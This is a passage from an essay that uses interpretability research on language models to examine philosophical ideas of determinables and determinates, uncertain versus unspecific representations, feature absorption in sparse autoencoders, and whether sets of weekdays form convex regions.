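| Monday and Wednesday | 38% smaller | Tuesday |
| Monday and Thursday | 78% smaller | Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday |

The measured radius was only 21–27% smaller at an even split than when the sentence pointed entirely to one day. For days two apart, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, whereas averaging would have reduced it to 0.35. The directions didn't fit averaging either, because for days two or three apart, the activations formed two clusters, each near one candidate's spoke, rather than gathering around a day in between. When the wording favoured the other candidate, 76–95% of the activations lined up with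 that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as the preference grew stronger. Neighbouring days were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the angle to the nearest spoke stayed at about 0.2 days, but the clusters are better evidence. If the 0.2 figure counts all seven spokes, it is weak evidence, because random angles would average 0.25 days from the nearest one.

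In terms of presence and value, the activation seems to keep one day as its value while its presence falls. Read literally, each activation represents one day weakly, so this is neither a gap nor a glut. That would be an odd way to represent "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday", because the sentence gives no reason to prefer either day, yet the activations fall into one cluster or the other. If we interpreted the radius as an average of probabilities, an activation at 77% of its usual distance along Monday's spoke would mean 77% Monday and 23% complete ignorance, which is not what the sentence conveys. So the plane probably doesn't record the probabilities this way. The model may store them in other dimensions, or it may store the two days at their own tokens and compute the probabilities only when needed.

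The choice of token makes the result harder to interpret. By the full stop, the model has processed both days, but the weekday circle is clearer at other tokens. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that the circle shrank to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name, and a decoder there could seldom recover the day better than chance. The model could therefore have represented both days fully earlier in the sentence, even if only a weak trace of one appears at the full stop.

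The main sentences also describe how often something happens, rather than uncertainty about it. If a woman's flight sometimes leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, there are many flights, and each leaves on one definite day. Someone who knew the timetable could say this without any doubt. Johnson's principle allows this case because the two days belong to different events. But Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with five other kinds of wording. Some, such as "Perhaps X, perhaps Y" and stated percentages, more naturally express doubt about a single event. They found the same pattern, although activations for numerical wordings were closer to the centre.

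Each sentence named two days, and none left the day unspecified the way "one day last week" does. The experiment therefore bears on determinate incompatibility but does not test requisite determination.

### Networks that represent probabilities

Other experiments show that networks can represent a spread of possibilities by averaging. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to predict sequences from simple random processes. At each step, such a process is in exactly one of a few hidden states, produces a symbol, and moves to its next state. An observer who sees only the symbols has to assign a probability to each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state.

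If η is the current belief state and the next symbol is *x*, the best possible update is

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾),

where each entry of the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process will produce *x* and move from one given state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a digit chosen at random from 0 and 1. Before seeing any digits, we should give each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. After "01", we know the next digit is the random one. After "10", either the 1 or the 0 was the random digit, so the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These are three different beliefs, but each gives the next digit exactly a one-half chance of being 0, so we could not tell them apart from the prediction alone.

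For a process with three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and an even split between two states lies halfway along an edge. In one such process, the beliefs that can arise form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs and recovered a close copy of the fractal. The copy remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it collapsed to a point when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

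An observer of another process could hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which led to the same prediction for the next symbol. The transformer represented these beliefs differently, although Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all its layers to see this. Distances between the activations matched distances between the beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched distances between the predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31.

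Here the hidden state always satisfies both principles, but what the network represents about it does not. A triangle also avoids the problem with the circle, because each belief about the three states has its own point. The equivalent for seven days would be a six-dimensional shape with seven corners, which a one-hot code provides. But these were small networks that had to track hidden states to predict well, so they show what is possible in a transformer, not how a large language model handles days of the week.

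In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). They recorded the activation at each comma, where the model predicts the next number. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a curve. When they varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500, the activations followed another curve, at right angles to the first.

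The model can therefore represent how spread out the numbers are separately from where they are centred. The angle and radius in the weekday plane could similarly represent the centre and spread of a belief with a single peak, such as "probably Sunday, or else a day either side". They could not represent "Saturday or Monday but not Sunday", just as a mean and a standard deviation can't show that a distribution has two peaks.

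Sarfati and colleagues also tried to shift the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving the activation in a straight line towards the average activation for 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions became much too spread out. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. An even mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224, so if the straight line blended two beliefs, we would expect it to widen the predictions. On this account, "about 500" is a distinct value rather than a mixture of 300 and 700.

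A wide predicted spread doesn't always mean that a model is uncertain about what it is seeing. A model could be sure that it was seeing numbers with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 and still predict a wide range for the next one, much as the traveller could know her timetable. Sarfati and colleagues partly separated the source's spread from the model's uncertainty by abruptly switching the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers while keeping the standard deviation the same. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. They interpret the wider spread as the model's uncertainty about what it was seeing.

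### Telling "unspecific" from "uncertain"

Probabilities are only one way a representation can be indefinite. Nanay's *Perceiving Indeterminately* contrasts two accounts of perception. On the standard account, perceptual states assign different probabilities to different propositions. On Nanay's alternative, the content is indeterminate because it consists of determinable properties. We could see something as coloured without assigning a probability to its being red.

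An *uncertain* activation would encode a probability for each of the seven days, even if the probabilities were all equal. An *unspecific* activation would represent a day without encoding any of these probabilities, so only it would represent a day without representing anything about which day.

The model's answers can't distinguish the two. If we ask Llama which day the library closed early, it has to give every possible next word a probability, so it will produce odds for the seven days whether or not it had any before we asked. We need to examine the activation before the question arrives, and an experiment could do this as follows:

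1. Train a decoder on sentences that state the odds for particular days, reading the activation at the same later word each time and using all the dimensions in which the days differ.
2. Apply the decoder to "She visited the office one day last week", and to a version in which an earlier sentence mentions that the office is closed at weekends.
3. Replace the part of the activation that the decoder uses with the corresponding part from a sentence in which the visit was probably on Thursday. Then ask which day it was.

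If the activation encodes uncertainty about the day, the decoder should return a probability of about one seventh for each day in the first version, and about one fifth for each day from Monday to Friday in the second. After the replacement, the model should give Thursday the highest probability.

If the activation is unspecific, mentioning the weekend closure should not change the decoded odds, even if the model correctly rules out the weekend when we ask. The decoder always returns some numbers, and for the first version they might happen to be equal, so we need to check whether the odds change when the closure is mentioned. The replacement might make the model favour Thursday in this case too, since we would have added odds that were not there before. It can therefore confirm that the model uses such odds, but not that it had any to begin with.

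The decoded odds might also change in response to the closure even though the replacement did not change the answer. The activation would then resemble Dretske's hen, with the information present but not yet in use. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on days of the week.

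## Do general features accompany specific ones?

Any Saturday is also a weekend day and a day of the week, by determinable inheritance. If the same holds for a network's features, an activation that represents Saturday should also represent the weekend and the day of the week in general.

A network could meet this prediction by having a separate weekend feature that activates alongside its Saturday feature. The activations for Saturday and Sunday could instead share a component. Or the network could have only a circle for the days of the week, and later layers could treat one stretch of it as the weekend. Most published tests concern first letters, animals or languages, so we have to infer how they apply to weekends.

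### A general entry with gaps

Sparse autoencoders often return features that seem to break the rule. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how dictionary entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, track the first letter of a word. One entry appeared to detect words that start with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines missed words and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the model could spell. Another entry, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed a case that belongs to the general one.

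The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for Saturday is *w* + *s*, where *w* is an arrow for the weekend and *s* is an arrow for whatever distinguishes Saturday. A dictionary with separate entries for *w* and *s* needs both to be active to rebuild this activation. A single entry for *w* + *s* rebuilds it equally well and lowers the training loss by λ, because only one entry is active. If other words also involve the weekend, the autoencoder may keep an entry for *w* as well. That entry would then respond to "weekend" but not to "Saturday", where inheritance requires it to be active.

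Chanin and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data with four features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, more general one, the entry for the general feature stopped responding to examples containing both, even though the researchers had put that feature in them. The entry for the second feature pointed along the sum of the two directions.

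### Whether the model or the tool fails

Chanin and colleagues had not put the features into Gemma themselves, so they needed other evidence that "starts with S" was present in Gemma's activation for "short". A linear classifier could recover the first letter from that activation. The "short" entry also pointed slightly in the classifier's S direction, with a cosine of 0.12. That cosine was about a fifth of the main S entry's, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

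The researchers then set the "short" entry to zero while the model named the word's first letter. This affected the model's preference for S far more than removing any other entry did. When they took the S direction out of the entry first, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore using a general S component on the word "short", and the autoencoder had assigned it to the wrong entry.

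On this evidence, the failure is in the tool. The evidence also limits what we can learn about models from the absorption rate. A case counts as absorption only if the classifier identifies the letter correctly and one specific entry, aligned with the classifier, has by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate would therefore exclude any cases where the model failed to represent the first letter.

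Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active entries. They thought they had underestimated the rate, partly because they didn't count cases in which the main entry responded weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, also detects partial absorption by checking whether the main entries account for all of the S direction in an activation.

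However, first letters are an imperfect example of determination. A word is "short" if it starts with S and continues with "hort", which is an ordinary conjunction of conditions. "Starts with S" is one of 26 determinates of a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues call two features a hierarchy whenever the specific one is never present without the general one. This is true of "red and round" and "red" as well as of scarlet and red. Their results therefore support a broader principle than determinable inheritance and can't distinguish determinates from conjunctions.

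### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to prevent absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder's dictionary contains smaller dictionaries, and each is trained to rebuild the activation on its own. In their main experiment, the smallest dictionary held the first 2,048 entries, the next held the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If only the largest dictionary contains the Saturday entry, a weekend entry in a smaller one has to respond to "Saturday", because otherwise the smaller dictionary would rebuild that activation badly.

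They trained these autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a standard design called BatchTopK. With an average of 40 active entries, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| **Absorption rate for first letters** | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| **Entries needed per letter, on average** | 3 | 1 |
| **Variation in activations explained** | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 entries had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the corresponding entry no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own entry. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 entries had both an entry for "Lily" and a general entry for female words without such gaps.

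*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists absorption among the faults of current autoencoders, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still uses the absorption score to measure their quality. In the second paper's example, an entry for S responds to seven of ten relevant words and other entries respond to the remaining three instead, which gives a score of 30%.

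The Matryoshka results confirm that the gaps depend on how researchers train the tool. But finding a general feature in a Matryoshka dictionary doesn't establish that the network has one. Suppose the arrows for the seven days have length 1, are equally common, and have a cosine of 0.2 with one another. If a small dictionary has room for only one entry for them, an entry along their average direction accounts for 31% of their squared length, while an entry along Monday's arrow accounts for 18%. Training would favour the general entry even if no later part of the network responded to days in general. We would need an intervention like the one on "short" to show that a later part does.

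### A parent plus a difference

If a general feature accompanies a specific one, the specific feature might consist of the general feature plus something else. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) report this structure in the directions that models use to score possible next words.

They hold that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between one animal and another. Adding a vector ℓ changes each word's score by the dot product of ℓ with that word's output direction, so the odds between "dog" and "cat" stay the same only if both words have the same product with ℓ. If a perfect animal vector exists, then every animal word has the same product with it, and by this measure "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog".

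The same reasoning applies to more specific concepts. Being a mammal doesn't make something more of an animal, so going from the animal vector to the mammal vector should leave the amount of "animal" unchanged:

ℓ(mammal) = ℓ(animal) + *d*, where ℓ(animal)·*d* = 0.

The vector for a specific concept is its parent concept's vector plus a difference vector perpendicular to the parent's. Park and colleagues measure these angles after whitening, which transforms the vocabulary's output vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

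"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tests its theory in Gemma and Llama 3 on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. When a concept's vector was estimated from 70% of its words, the vectors for the other 30% had roughly the predicted inner product with it, while those for random words had an inner product near zero. The angle between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's was also close to 90 degrees.

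In another test, they added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". On average, the log odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.13, while the log odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair rose or fell by a factor of about three. These changes follow from the output directions alone, whatever text the model is processing, so the test provides no evidence about earlier layers.

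### How much the right angle shows

Some of this structure arises automatically. Let *s* and *u* be the arrows for Saturday and Sunday, and suppose they have equal length. If we define the weekend vector as their average, then

*s* = (*s* + *u*)/2 + (*s* − *u*)/2.

The dot product of the two terms on the right is (‖*s*‖² − ‖*u*‖²)/4, which is zero because *s* and *u* have equal length. Saturday is therefore the weekend plus a difference at right angles to it, whatever the angle between *s* and *u*. The same is true of Tuesday and Thursday, or of Saturday and "teapot", if their arrows have equal length.

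*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection more generally. It reports the same geometry for nonsense categories and for output directions that were never trained. Whitening pushes the vocabulary's directions towards right angles, and random vectors in about 2,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The critique also gives joy and sadness as an example of opposites that come out at right angles.

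Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. When that vector was estimated, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and their difference was 0.68, far from a right angle. Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines and added several. When the researchers shuffled the output directions among the words, the right angles remained, because the words used to estimate each child concept were still among those used for its parent. When they drew 70% of the words separately for each concept, the right angles disappeared from the shuffled data but not from the real data.

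The real vocabulary therefore has some hierarchical structure that chance and overlapping word lists don't explain. But Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute it to which words occur together in text, a simpler explanation than a need to steer concepts separately. They found that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to co-occur, and that this association falls off roughly exponentially with distance. In their fitted curve for organisms, the association is 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", two steps apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", four steps apart.

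From this pattern they proved that the strongest directions of variation in word embeddings should separate broad groups before narrow ones. For example, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in simple word embeddings and in Gemma's output directions. Parents and differences were also nearly at right angles in embeddings built only from the fitted curve. On this account, the geometry is real but doesn't show that the model has a mechanism for hierarchies. Karkada and colleagues explained the circle of months in a similar way.

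### Genus and species, or determination

The equation for "mammal" resembles a traditional definition by genus and species, in which a species is its genus plus a distinguishing condition. Johnson contrasted such definitions with determination, since red is not colour plus a further ingredient. A vector for Saturday that equalled the vector for the weekend plus a separate difference might suggest that the network represents Saturday as a conjunction.

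Many of WordNet's categories do suit that reading. A mammal is an animal that feeds its young on milk, and we can state that condition without mentioning mammals. But Johnson held that even this condition fixes a second determinable, which the broader group already had but its definition left unstated, so the condition does not really come from outside. Animals in general either feed their young in some way or leave them to feed themselves, and the definition of a mammal specifies feeding them on milk.

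But adding vectors doesn't show what kind of property they represent. Lyon's position on a map is the centre of France plus a displacement, yet being in Lyon is not being in France plus a second property. The weekday cone described earlier also makes each day the sum of two perpendicular parts, its height and its position on the circle, but it doesn't follow that the position represents anything without a day.

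A conjunction requires more than a sum, because its second part must make sense without the first. "Red and round" meets this condition, since something can be round without being red. To show that a network treats "mammal" as a conjunction, researchers would have to add the difference *d* to activations that don't concern animals and find that it has a consistent meaning there. The published tests of the geometry don't include this step, so Park and colleagues' result is compatible with both interpretations.

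A test on languages gives some support to determination. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) looked for the same structure in models including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Sets of three languages from one family formed a triangle and sets of four formed a tetrahedron, both roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. More similar languages were also closer together. The family's vector can't account for these unequal distances because, like the shared weekday arrow, it is the same for every member. The features that distinguish languages within a family must therefore be more alike for some languages than for others, as we would expect of determinates. However, conjunctions that share some of their conditions could produce the same pattern.

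### Saturday morning

"Saturday morning" is more specific than "Saturday", and we can understand it in either of the two ways Johnson distinguished, as a day together with a part of the day or as a short range of values of a single determinable, the time of the week.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to use the first arrangement, because Gupta and colleagues found that clock time varies in a direction almost at right angles to the weekday plane. In Johnson's notation, a capital letter stands for an unspecified determinable and a small letter for one of its values. If *D* is the day and *H* the hour, "Saturday" is *dH* and "Saturday morning" is *dh*. Adding "morning" specifies the hour without changing the day.

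The right angle is only part of the case for this, for the same reasons as with animals and mammals. A stronger reason is that "morning" makes sense with any day. Researchers could test whether this holds in the model by subtracting its activation for "Saturday" from its activation for "Saturday morning" and adding the difference to its activation for "Tuesday". If the model then predicted morning hours and still gave "Tuesday" when prompted for the day, it would be combining two independent values. Nobody seems to have published this test.

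Showing that a general feature is present whenever a specific one is doesn't establish that the specific feature is a determinate of the general one, because a conjunction also entails each of its parts. For example, anything that happened on Saturday morning happened on Saturday, whether "morning" is a second property or a more precise value of the same property.

### Which sets of days form a region

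"Saturday" and "weekend", by contrast, could both come from the weekday circle, with the weekend as a region that contains two of the seven points. In the same regular heptagon of radius 1, an arrow of length 1 pointing halfway between Saturday and Sunday has a dot product of 0.90 with both weekend days, 0.22 with Friday and Monday, and a negative value with the other three. A unit that becomes active when the dot product is above 0.5 therefore detects the weekend.

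This unit would satisfy inheritance even if the activation had no separate weekend component. Any activation at Saturday's corner is on the weekend side of the line, so it would activate the unit. A point midway between Saturday and Sunday, where Engels and colleagues found the word "weekend" in Mistral, would also activate it.

If the days of the week are arranged in order at the corners of a flat heptagon, no straight line can separate Tuesday and Thursday from the other five days. The segment from Tuesday to Thursday crosses the segment from Wednesday to Sunday. If a line put Tuesday and Thursday on one side and Wednesday and Sunday on the other, the crossing point would have to be on both sides. A single weighted sum with a threshold can therefore pick out neighbouring days, but not this pair.

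The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors made a similar restriction part of a theory of concepts. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he proposed that natural properties are convex regions, which means that if two points belong to a region, every point between them does too. For example, we expect any color between two shades of red to be red. He connected convexity with learning from typical examples. If we remember one typical case of each category and assign every new case to the category whose typical case is nearest, the resulting regions of an ordinary flat space are always convex.

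Funkhouser's conditions contain no such restriction and count any proper subset of the week as a determinate. Leaving out the empty set and the whole week, there are 126 subsets. The rules differ greatly in how many they accept:

| Rule | Sets accepted | Weekend | Monday to Friday | Tuesday and Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funkhouser: any proper subset | 126 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A straight line can cut the set off on a flat heptagon | 42 | Yes | Yes | No |
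| The set contains every day on the shortest route between its members | 28 | Yes | No | No |

The last row applies Gärdenfors's idea to distances counted in days. Oddly, this excludes the working week, because the shortest route from Friday to Monday passes through Saturday and Sunday. The weaker rule that a set must have no gaps therefore fits our ordinary categories best, and it accepts the same 42 sets as the straight line.

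These restrictions also depend on the number of dimensions. The average activations for the seven days in Llama span six dimensions, so they are the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. A flat cut can therefore separate any of the 126 sets from the remaining days, so convexity excludes none of them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a related objection to Park and colleagues, who represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a shape with one corner for each member. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any list of words would form such a shape.

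A network can also group days that a single cut cannot separate from the rest. Many university courses meet on Tuesdays and Thursdays, for example, and a model could recognise this pair by combining a Tuesday detector with a Thursday detector. Its success would not show that the pair forms a natural region of the weekday circle. A more informative test would be to train a model on invented rules, some covering neighbouring days and others covering scattered ones, and compare how many examples it needs to learn each kind. If the model used the circle to generalise, it should learn the rules for neighbouring days faster, and it should tend to apply a rule taught only for Monday and Wednesday to Tuesday as well.
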